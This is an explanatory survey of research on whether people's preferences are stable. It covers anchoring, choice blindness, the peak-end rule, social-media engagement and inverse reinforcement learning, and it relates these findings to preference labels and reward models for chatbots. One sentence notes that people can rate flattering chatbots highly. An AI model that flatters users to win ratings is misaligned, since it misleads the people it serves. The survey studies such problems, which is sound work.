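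In *Preference Discovery* (2019), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig studied how much people would discover about their preferences if Plott were right. They recruited 646 people online to play a game in which they could buy bread and ten invented fruits. Players earned points, which the experimenters converted to real money. Each unit of bread was worth 65 points. Each unit of fruit was worth between 50 and 80, but players at first saw only a guess, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some players and 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. The game lasted 10 or 20 rounds, and the selection of fruits changed each round.

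Suppose a fruit is worth 75 points but the player guesses 55, and bread is worth 65. If she always buys what looks best, she will buy bread and lose 10 points a unit. She will never find out, because only buying the fruit would correct her guess. A more adventurous player might try the fruit once, expecting to lose 10 points, in the hope of finding something better to buy for the rest of the game.

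Players learned most but not all of their preferences. By the end of 20 rounds they had tried about 87 percent of the goods on average, and half of the players had tried everything, compared with only 16 percent in the shorter game. Reversals mostly happened early, as the hypothesis predicts. But three quarters of those who played 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last five, and on average players underestimated the goods they had never tried by about 15 points. The untried goods were underestimated because players often left a fruit alone when their guess was too low, whereas they bought it and found out when their guess was too high.

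This weakens a common argument for stable preferences, because someone who makes the same choices month after month may have stopped looking before she found out what she likes. Delaney and colleagues make this point, and mention one author who went without celeriac for years because she assumed it was nasty. The experiment can't show whether people have tastes before they discover them, though, since the experimenters gave every fruit a true value. Someone who believes that trying celeriac partly creates the liking for it would not say that the author simply discovered a taste she already had.

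Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had helped to establish that people construct preferences, argued in 2008 that his field had taken this idea too far. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) quote his definition of inherent preferences as "stable preference components or dispositions" that people have long before anyone tests them. Such a preference can lie dormant. Simonson's example was a pillow he immediately liked in a shop, and Kivetz and colleagues add the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate but turns out to prefer it to broccoli. The child could not have reported this preference in advance, but it would be odd to say that the experimenter created it by offering the chocolate.

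Simonson also argued that because surprising effects get attention, researchers design tasks to produce them, often with unrealistic options and without checking whether the effect lasts until the following week. Kivetz and colleagues agree, and point out that many of the effects depend on stable preferences. In one well-known example, adding a third option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes more people choose A. This can happen only if people already prefer higher quality or lower prices. The third option changes how they trade quality against price.

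That seems a fair correction to the claim that preferences are always constructed, but it is harder to use as a theory. Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is difficult to test whether a choice came from an inherent preference, and they wonder whether the pillow awakened one in Simonson or something about the shop made him want it. If a researcher can always propose a dormant preference after seeing a choice, the idea has the same weakness as Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes.

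### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Both the market experiments and the discovery hypothesis treat consistent choices as a good sign. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec gave a reason to doubt this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer equipment. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The offers were real, and some students would end up buying something.

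Students with social security numbers in the top fifth offered an average of 56 dollars for a cordless keyboard, while students in the bottom fifth offered 16, even though the numbers had nothing to do with the keyboard's value. The numbers had similar effects on offers for the other products. Yet more than 95 percent of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because the general level of a student's offers depended on an irrelevant number but the offers made sense relative to one another.

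They got a similar result with an annoying noise, which had no market price for students to go by. Students heard the noise through headphones, and the experimenters asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. All the students then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises.

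An economist who studied only one of these students would see nothing wrong. The student's prices would rise sensibly with the length of the noise, and her decisions could pass Afriat's test for the existence of a utility function. The problem appears only when we compare her with another student who started from a different number. Consistent answers therefore rule out some kinds of carelessness, but they don't show that the answers come from a preference the student had before the questions began.

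The size of the effect is in doubt. Bergman and colleagues repeated the shopping experiment with Swedish students in 2010 and found a strong effect, although it was weaker in people who did better on tests of cognitive ability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects in 2012 with common goods and lotteries. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, they got a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In the original experiment, a random number tripled what people would pay for a keyboard, but that may not be typical. The logical point holds even if the typical effect is small, because one example is enough to show that orderly answers can depend on an accident.

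How much this matters for preference labels depends on the kind of label. If an arbitrary start raises all of a rater's scores by two points, her scores are misleading next to another rater's, but she still ranks the answers in the same order. Comparisons would be unaffected, and so would a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to them. But a rater can also make an arbitrary start on a trade-off. Someone who isn't sure whether to prefer short answers or thorough ones might pick a short one in her first comparison because she is in a hurry, decide that she is looking for brevity, and apply that rule to the next two hundred pairs. Her labels would be consistent, but they might have favored thorough answers just as consistently if she hadn't been in a hurry at the start.

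### Defending a choice one did not make

Most people would expect a rater to notice if someone swapped her answers for their opposites. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On a few occasions, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

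People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down seconds earlier. Some mentioned details that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

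People have little reason to care about strangers' faces, so the group moved on to morality and politics. In a survey on moral questions, reported in 2012, a hidden strip of paper reversed the meaning of two statements after people had marked how far they agreed. When people read their answers back, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it. During a Swedish election campaign, the researchers secretly altered voters' answers to questions on which the left and right disagreed, so that each voter's overall score favoured the other side. The voters detected at most 22 percent of the changes, and 92 percent of them accepted the altered score. By the end, almost half were willing to consider changing sides.

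The results of the face experiments may mean that people never had much of a preference to remember. They may also mean that people had a reason for their choice but forgot what they picked, trusted a printed form in their own handwriting more than their memory, or didn't want to accuse a polite researcher of cheating. The same explanations could partly account for the results of the rater experiments in *Aligning to Illusions*. The explanations people gave do show that a fluent justification is poor evidence of where a choice came from. Asking raters to write down their reasons may make them pay more attention, but developers can't assume that those reasons produced the labels.

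Follow-up experiments suggest that the swaps can change people's preferences as well as go unnoticed. When participants chose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick a face they had earlier been misled into thinking they preferred. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people who had accepted false versions of their political answers moved towards those answers, and some of the change remained a week later. The researchers had given them no argument for the new position. The participants produced most of the arguments themselves while explaining what they took to be their own opinion.

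### When each view fits

Kivetz and colleagues describe a formula that Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993 and that makes room for both views. It says that the value of an option x in a setting S is

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

In this model, v is the value a person gets from an option regardless of the setting, g is what the setting adds, and θ is how much the setting counts. Suppose v is 5 for answer A and 2 for answer B, and the layout, order and wording of the question add at most 1 point in total to either answer. The person will pick A in any of these settings. If v is instead 2.5 for A and 2 for B, a setting that adds 1 point only to B makes the person pick B. The stable-preference view therefore approximates the same person's choices well in the first case but badly in the second.

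The casino bets were a pair of the second kind, since they had the same expected value and people chose them about equally often. Experimenters who want to show that questions shape answers have good reason to look for such pairs, so percentages like 87 don't measure how often ordinary preferences reverse. They are evidence that when two options are close, people err in a consistent direction, and whoever picks the method of asking has some control over the result.

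Familiarity also matters, but its effect depends on the kind of experience. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, introduced 84 students to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. One group only read descriptions of the noises, a second also heard them, a third chose between noises where one option was obviously better, and a fourth made choices that involved trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pair. Preferences developed and settled fastest in the group that had faced trade-offs.

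Hoeffler and Ariely take this to mean that both schools are right some of the time, because people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones as they gain experience. They compare a man buying his first pushchair, who doesn't know whether a heavy one is solid or just heavy, with a mother who has already carried one up the stairs. Her preference may have started as a guess, but she has since been able to test it. The students in the noise experiment got less feedback, because they heard only the noises they chose.

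The evidence for stable preferences is strongest when the options clearly differ, the person has dealt with similar ones before, and she can notice the consequences of a bad choice. Many everyday requests to a chatbot meet these conditions. Someone who asks for a recipe and ends up with a collapsed cake learns something she can use next time. But a paid rater who compares two long summaries of an insurance contract, on a subject she has never studied, usually moves on to the next pair without finding out which summary would have left a customer uninsured.

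## Whether people choose what is good for them, 1993 to 2025

People who live with the results of their choices have a chance to choose better next time, but they learn from what they remember. In the early 1990s, psychologists found that how long an experience lasts has little effect on how painful or pleasant people remember it being. Someone can therefore have a stable preference, act on it repeatedly, and still choose what is worse for her.

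### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separated two things that economists had called utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and economists infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is while the person lives through it, which is roughly what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Experienced utility is one version of the wellbeing reading of true utility.

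Economists ignored experienced utility because they thought nobody could measure it and nobody needed to, since a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose them. Kahneman and his co-authors answer the second point with the example of a man who has profound amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

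People with ordinary memories make milder errors of the same kind. In a Toronto hospital, patients having a colonoscopy reported their pain every minute and later rated the whole procedure. The average of their worst pain and their pain in the last moments predicted these ratings well (correlation 0.67). The length of the procedure varied a lot but had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.03). Kahneman and colleagues call this pattern the peak-end rule.

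### The cold-water experiment

If people judge an unpleasant episode by its peak and its end, adding milder pain at the end should improve their memory of it. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether the added pain would also change what people chose. They had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice, and varied which trial came first. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for 30 more seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which still hurt, but less for most students. The experimenters then told each student that he would repeat one of the trials and let him choose which.

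Of the 32 students, 22 picked the long trial. None would have if they had wanted as little pain as possible. The students also recorded their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, it fell by at least two points in the last half-minute of the long trial, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average. If we take 8.5 as the worst moment of both trials, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one. Of these 21 students, 17 picked the long trial, compared with only 5 of the other 11, as we would expect if the warmer ending made the difference. When the experimenters repeated the study without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 people picked the long trial.

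Kahneman and colleagues call this choice a mistake. They doubt that any student would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water if someone had offered him a dry towel after 60 seconds. Most of the students knew the long trial had lasted longer but didn't use this knowledge when choosing. When researchers described such trials side by side to other people, almost everyone preferred the short one.

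The case for calling it a mistake is strong, but a less unpleasant memory can be useful. In a later trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a random half, without telling them. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. If that made them more willing to have another examination when they needed one, the extra discomfort might have been worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that most who had experienced both versions would choose the longer one again. They thought it might be hard to say which of these preferences should count.

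A user who rates a long chatbot conversation after it ends is also judging from memory. But the pattern may not carry over, because the episodes in the experiments were short, people were passive during them, and none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments.

### Adding up moments

To say which of any two experiences is better, we need a way to combine their moments. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose adding them up, so that total utility is the area under a curve of how good or bad each moment feels. An hour at a steady 2 is then worth as much as half an hour at 4. Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes gave no way to test the claim that people maximise utility. With this measure, we can test it by comparing what people choose with how it felt, measured separately.

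The sum requires strong assumptions, including separability and time neutrality. Separability means that if one stretch of experience is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after. Time neutrality means that the order of the moments doesn't matter, so a holiday that starts badly and ends well is exactly as good as one with the same moments that starts well and ends badly. Many people would disagree, and not only because of how they would remember the holiday. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, argues that both assumptions raise philosophical problems. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) adds that the measure must capture everything relevant about how a moment feels, and that each episode must be independent of any others it is combined with. It may be hard to find episodes that meet both conditions.

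The cold-water result doesn't depend on most of this. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, so we only have to accept that adding pain doesn't make an experience better. Few real choices are so simple. Someone choosing between two jobs gets more of one good thing and less of another, and may care about things other than how her days feel.

### What people would choose and what would make them happier

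In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about hypothetical choices. In one, a job pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but allows only six. People said which job they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life. Some versions of the survey asked about life satisfaction, or about how happy people would feel in a typical week.

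On average, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. When they disagreed, it was usually in the same direction. The table shows some of the results, rounded to whole percentages. It leaves out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Choice | Group | Both answers agree | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
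| Sleep or income | National sample | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| Sleep or income | Students | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Education or social life | Students | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| Interesting work or a practical career | Students | 62 | 35 | 3 |
| Apple or orange | Students | 95 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers included the apple and the orange as a check, because they could think of no reason to choose a fruit except to enjoy it. If people were answering carelessly, we would expect their choices and their predictions of happiness to disagree to a similar extent there. In all seven scenarios that offered more money in exchange for something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

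Asking the same person both questions might have encouraged her to make her answers match, or to look for a difference between them. The working-paper version, *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), describes in more detail a check in which separate groups of people in a Denver waiting room each answered one question. In the sleep scenario, 44 percent would choose the higher-paid job, but only 34 percent thought it would make them more satisfied with life. The other scenarios tested this way in Denver showed almost no difference, although comparing separate groups is a less sensitive test. The gap for sleep and income therefore seems solid, but the others are less certain.

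The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel, which would mean the gaps are mistakes. But the students also predicted how each option would affect their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status. These predictions all helped to explain what they would choose, even after accounting for their own happiness. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that researchers have misread what people want. For example, a student might knowingly take a duller job to support her parents.

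Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choice. But the choices were hypothetical and the feelings were predicted. If people mispredict what will make them happy, their answers about choice and happiness can agree but both be wrong.

### Counting only the choices that never conflict

If neither happiness nor any single choice can serve as the standard for what is good for a person, we could try to build a standard from all of her choices together. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) does this without assuming that a true preference lies behind the choices. Roughly, its criterion is that A is better than B for someone only if she never chooses B when A is available, however the options are presented.

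In an experiment with coffee mugs, people choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while people who already owned the mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Someone who gave both values, depending on whether she owned the mug, would choose the mug over $2 and take $10 over the mug in either situation. At $5, she would keep a mug she owned but otherwise take the money, so Bernheim and Rangel would leave the mug and $5 unranked.

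This ranking cannot form a loop. If A ruled out B, B ruled out C and C ruled out A, a person offered all three would have no option left to choose, but people do choose something. The argument requires knowing what the person would choose from all three. A developer who only collects comparisons between two answers doesn't have that information, and the comparisons can still form a loop.

When choices conflict a lot, this cautious approach ranks few options. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to set aside choices that people made without properly understanding their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. We don't infer that these visitors want to be hit by a car, because they weren't paying attention to the traffic, and we rely instead on choices they make when they are. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake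 as a choice that is made under suspect conditions and conflicts with choices made under better ones.

That works well for traffic but is harder to apply to the cold-water trials. People pick the long trial after experiencing both, and the short trial after reading a description. We can discount the first choice because the students neglected duration, or the second because a description is a poor substitute for experience. If we discount neither, we can't rank the trials.

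### Correcting for mistakes

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen if they had not made a mistake. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who developed the idea of nudging people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director has to arrange the food somehow, so Sunstein and Thaler recommend the arrangement that she thinks will leave customers best off by the customers' own judgement.

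*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this method assumes each of us has a perfectly rational inner person, and that our psychology distorts what that person wants. Economists who use the method explain the distortions in detail but not how the inner person forms preferences.

In a field experiment, office workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they made the choice in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so some workers seem to have made a mistake, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing the apple or the Mars bar. Hunger may exaggerate the appeal of chocolate, or people may forget how good it is when they are full. Infante and colleagues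 accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as picking the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity because the prices are confusing. Nobody wants to pay more for the same thing, but there is no such objective ranking of snacks.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman had defended corrected preferences as a way to measure welfare, though he had serious reservations about using nudges as policy. After he replied to the criticism, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in *On the Econ within* that he did not fully endorse the approach they criticized. A later reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to keep the method without assuming that each person contains an inner rational agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On this account,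 correcting someone's preferences means finding a coherent set, which no inner agent needs to have held already.

This answers the complaint about a hidden person, but it doesn't settle the choice of snack, because always wanting apples and always wanting Mars bars are both coherent. To pick between them, we would need to know more of what the worker cares about, such as whether he is trying to lose weight.

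### Paying people to leave social media

Social media companies record billions of choices and rank posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent. This treats use as a revealed preference. Economists have tested that assumption by paying people to stop using social media.

In 2018, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly selected some of those who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person to the 54th percentile.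 Afterwards, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and valued it less.

The benefit may be smaller than that. Researchers ran a much larger experiment, with about 35,000 users, before the 2020 election and reported its effects on mood in 2025. Leaving Facebook for six weeks instead of one improved users' emotional wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. These averages don't show that most people would be better off without the products. People may also accept slightly lower spirits in exchange for news and contact with friends, much as Benjamin's students gave up some happiness for other things.

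Self-control problems give a more direct reason to doubt that use reflects what people want. Someone who used her phone exactly as much as she wished would have little reason to use a tool that restricts it. In an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, published in 2022, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants such a tool. Those participants set their own limits, without being paid to, and cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. The researchers also estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, a figure that, unlike the 22-minute reduction, depends on their model of habit and self-control.

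People's choices also depend on what others choose. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students would need to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. They would pay an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A student may be sensible to stay on TikTok while others do, but her use doesn't show that she is glad the product exists.

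### When more use means less benefit

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a model of a company that wants to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If a post grips her impulsive side, she goes on to the next one. Otherwise, her considered side decides whether to continue.

In a simplified version, a woman opens an app that has five posts worth seeing. Each is worth 3 points to her considered side, and she loses 1 point for the time spent on every post she looks at. She would like to stop after five, but each post from the fifth on has a probability p of hooking her into looking at one more. The expected number of extra posts is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). The table compares this feed with two attempts to improve it.

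| Feed | Posts worth seeing | Chance of a hook | Extra posts | Total posts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More gripping | 5 | 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| More useful | 10 | 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

Both changes raise her use from 6 posts to 14, but one nearly eliminates her benefit and the other nearly doubles it. A company that counts posts can't tell the two changes apart, even with more of the same data. If the chance of a hook rises to 0.95, she looks at 24 posts and ends up 9 points worse off than if she had never opened the app. If her considered side foresees this, she may delete the app, so very gripping content can eventually reduce engagement as well.

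The model takes the woman's considered values as given, so it does not cover recommenders that alter tastes. It also assumes that only her considered values count. That is plausible for someone who wants to get to bed, but critics of the idea of an inner rational agent could ask why her enjoyment of a silly video should count for nothing.

### Ranking by what users say they want

A company could also ask users what they want to see. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared this approach with engagement-based ranking on Twitter, now called X. They collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had selected for about 800 users, along with the most recent posts from accounts those users followed, and asked the users to rate them.

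Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But they did not prefer its selection of political posts to the recent ones. The algorithm selected more posts that expressed anger or attacked the other side, and users reported that its political selection made them feel worse about their political opponents.

Like these ratings, preference labels are stated preferences, so they avoid some of the problems with using engagement, although people can also give high ratings to flattering chatbots. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and less hostility towards the other side. But ranking by stated preferences could also show users more posts from people who already agreed with them. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether we care about what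 users want to read today or what they would want after hearing the other side.

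## Inferring what fallible people want, 2000 to 2022

A company that ranks posts by clicks or ratings needs a rule for inferring what people want from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out a general version of this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a score for each action in each situation, and a machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

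A machine could copy the behaviour instead, but if it copied a driver, it would also copy his wrong turns, and it would have nothing to copy in a new town. If it had inferred that he wanted to get home quickly and disliked motorways, it could find him a better route. A wrong reward does no harm if the aim is only to imitate someone well, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to learn what the person wants.

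### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell assumed that the person behaves optimally. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, and doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is optimal.

Two rewards can also assign points to different parts of a plan and still lead to the same choices. Suppose a man drives home every evening. One possible reward gives him 20 points for getting home and takes away 1 for every minute on the road. A second does the same, but also gives him 10 points for reaching the bakery and takes them away when he leaves. If points count equally whenever he earns them, each trip home has the same total under both rewards, so he would choose the same routes. Someone who saw only the second reward might still think he was fond of the bakery.

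These differences are mostly harmless, because the rewards rank plans in the same order. The ambiguity is more serious if he takes a bus that is both cheaper and quicker than the train, since he might care about money or about time. We could find out which by watching what he does when a faster but more expensive train starts running. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved more generally that if people's behaviour includes a certain kind of randomness, observing them in sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward.

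### A formula for imperfect choosers

Real people don't always pick what they like best. The standard model of an imperfect chooser gives each option i a value v_i and sets the probability of choosing it at

P(i) = exp(β × v_i) / (sum of exp(β × v_j) over all the options j)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the more valuable option. The table shows how often someone who values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and juice at 0 would order each drink.

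| β | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | less than 1% |

When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes close to always ordering tea. Researchers call this kind of person Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational. She makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

With only two options, A and B, we can divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(β × v_A), which gives

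P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (v_A − v_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each reward r equal to β × v. Fitting a reward model to preference labels is therefore a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which every decision has two options.

The labels determine only the product of β and the difference in value. If 75 percent of labels favour A, the product is 1.10. The raters may be fairly careful people with a mild preference (a β of 1 and a difference of 1.10) or careless people with a strong one (a β of 0.1 and a difference of 11).

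Developers usually treat β as fixed. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* because a fixed β treats every error as random noise of the same strength. Their example is a well-known puzzle in which people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 80 percent of raters made this mistake, the formula would give the wrong answer a reward ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than the right answer.

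### Separating wants from mistakes

To correct for people's mistakes, a machine has to learn both what they want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner that turns the reward into actions, which are all an observer sees. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs.

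Suppose a woman takes the bus to work when it rains and walks when it is dry. The table gives three explanations and the points her options get under each.

| Planner | Bus in rain | Walk in rain | Bus when dry | Walk when dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest score | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Perverse: picks the lowest score | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Habit: bus if wet, otherwise walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

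All three explanations predict exactly what she does. In the first, she likes to stay dry and to walk in good weather. In the second, she wants the opposite but always acts against her own wishes. In the third, she doesn't care. An assistant booking her transport would put her on the bus in the rain if it used the first explanation and make her walk if it used the second.

No new situation can distinguish the rational planner with the original reward from the perverse planner with the reversed reward, because the two would always act the same way. This differs from the case of the bus and the train, where a new situation could tell us what the man cared about. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit any behaviour if we choose the planner to match, since we can always choose one that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

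Acting cautiously doesn't protect an assistant either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about learning from corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, it will do at least half as badly as possible under some reward that fits the evidence. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

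Opposite wants can explain the same action even when the person is sensible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong hand in poker, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money, and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large sum, and have judged from his confidence that he has the winning pair. Watching her in a game where she knew Bob's cards would help show which she wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann add that we already rely on a great many assumptions when we interpret other people.

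### Whether simplicity picks the right explanation

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They argue that choosing the pair with the shortest program would not reliably find the right one.

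1. Any program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the person's behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into a fixed habit with a reward of zero. The habit explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation there is.
2. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.
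3. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than these. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, for example how far an irrelevant social security number raises someone's offer for a keyboard or a box of chocolates.

The third step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. Human wants and biases are complicated, but so is the behaviour they produce. Because they produce it, a program that simulates them might be the shortest way to describe it. Even then, the second step would still be a problem, because we couldn't tell from simplicity whether the person wanted the reward or its opposite. The shortest program might also have dozens of parts, none of which was clearly a want or a mistake.

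We could add a rule against extreme explanations, such as one that puts all the complexity in the planner and none in the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the rule would still allow other bad explanations. For example, one could be that the woman follows a habit on weekdays and maximises a made-up reward at weekends.

A better reply is that we can use what we know about how people reason instead of relying on simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann agree with much of this. People constantly judge what others want and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough.

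If we make the modest assumption that people are more likely to choose what they value more, the woman is neither perverse nor indifferent, since an indifferent person would choose at random. The formula with β rests on this assumption, which seems good enough for tea and coffee, or for the two explanations of why the sky is blue. But it implies that people want whatever they usually choose, so it gives the wrong result in the Linda puzzle.

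Correcting such errors requires a further assumption about which regular patterns are mistakes. For the Linda puzzle, that assumption comes from logic. For the office workers who ordered more unhealthy snacks in the late afternoon, it depends on whether hunger distorts a choice, and people can disagree about that. Asking the workers may not settle it, because people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Modest assumptions therefore seem enough to rule out absurd explanations and correct errors that everyone recognises, but they don't settle cases where reasonable people disagree about what counts as an error.

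### What uncertain decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found that what people want can be easier to infer when they are uncertain about the facts, because uncertainty forces them to weigh one kind of mistake against another.

Suppose a man declines a treatment when the chance that he is ill is 30 percent, but accepts it when the chance is 40 percent. Let a be the harm, in his view, of having the treatment when he is healthy, and b the harm of going without it when he is ill. If the chance of illness is q, treatment has an expected harm of (1 − q) × a, and declining has an expected harm of q × b. He should accept when

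q ≥ a/(a + b)

His threshold lies between 30 and 40 percent, so he considers a missed illness 1.5 to 2.33 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If he also accepts at 35 percent, the range narrows to 1.86 to 2.33.

A patient who always knew whether he was ill would accept treatment when ill and decline it when healthy. He would make the same choices if he thought a missed illness was a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can use such decisions, however many there are, to recover the probability of illness at which he would accept treatment. They give the example of an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller who might have a dangerous disease. No official would quarantine the traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, but if he has symptoms and no test result, the decision shows how the official weighs public health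 against freedom of movement.

The number of decisions needed to estimate the threshold depends on how many fall near it. If the chances of illness are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, about 74 decisions are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, about 740 are needed.

The method can also handle some imperfect deciders. A doctor in a busy emergency room might consider only blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the observer knows this and the doctor makes the best use of those two measurements, the observer can still recover her threshold from a similar number of decisions. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor is ignoring, the observer needs more decisions, and some extra technical conditions must hold.

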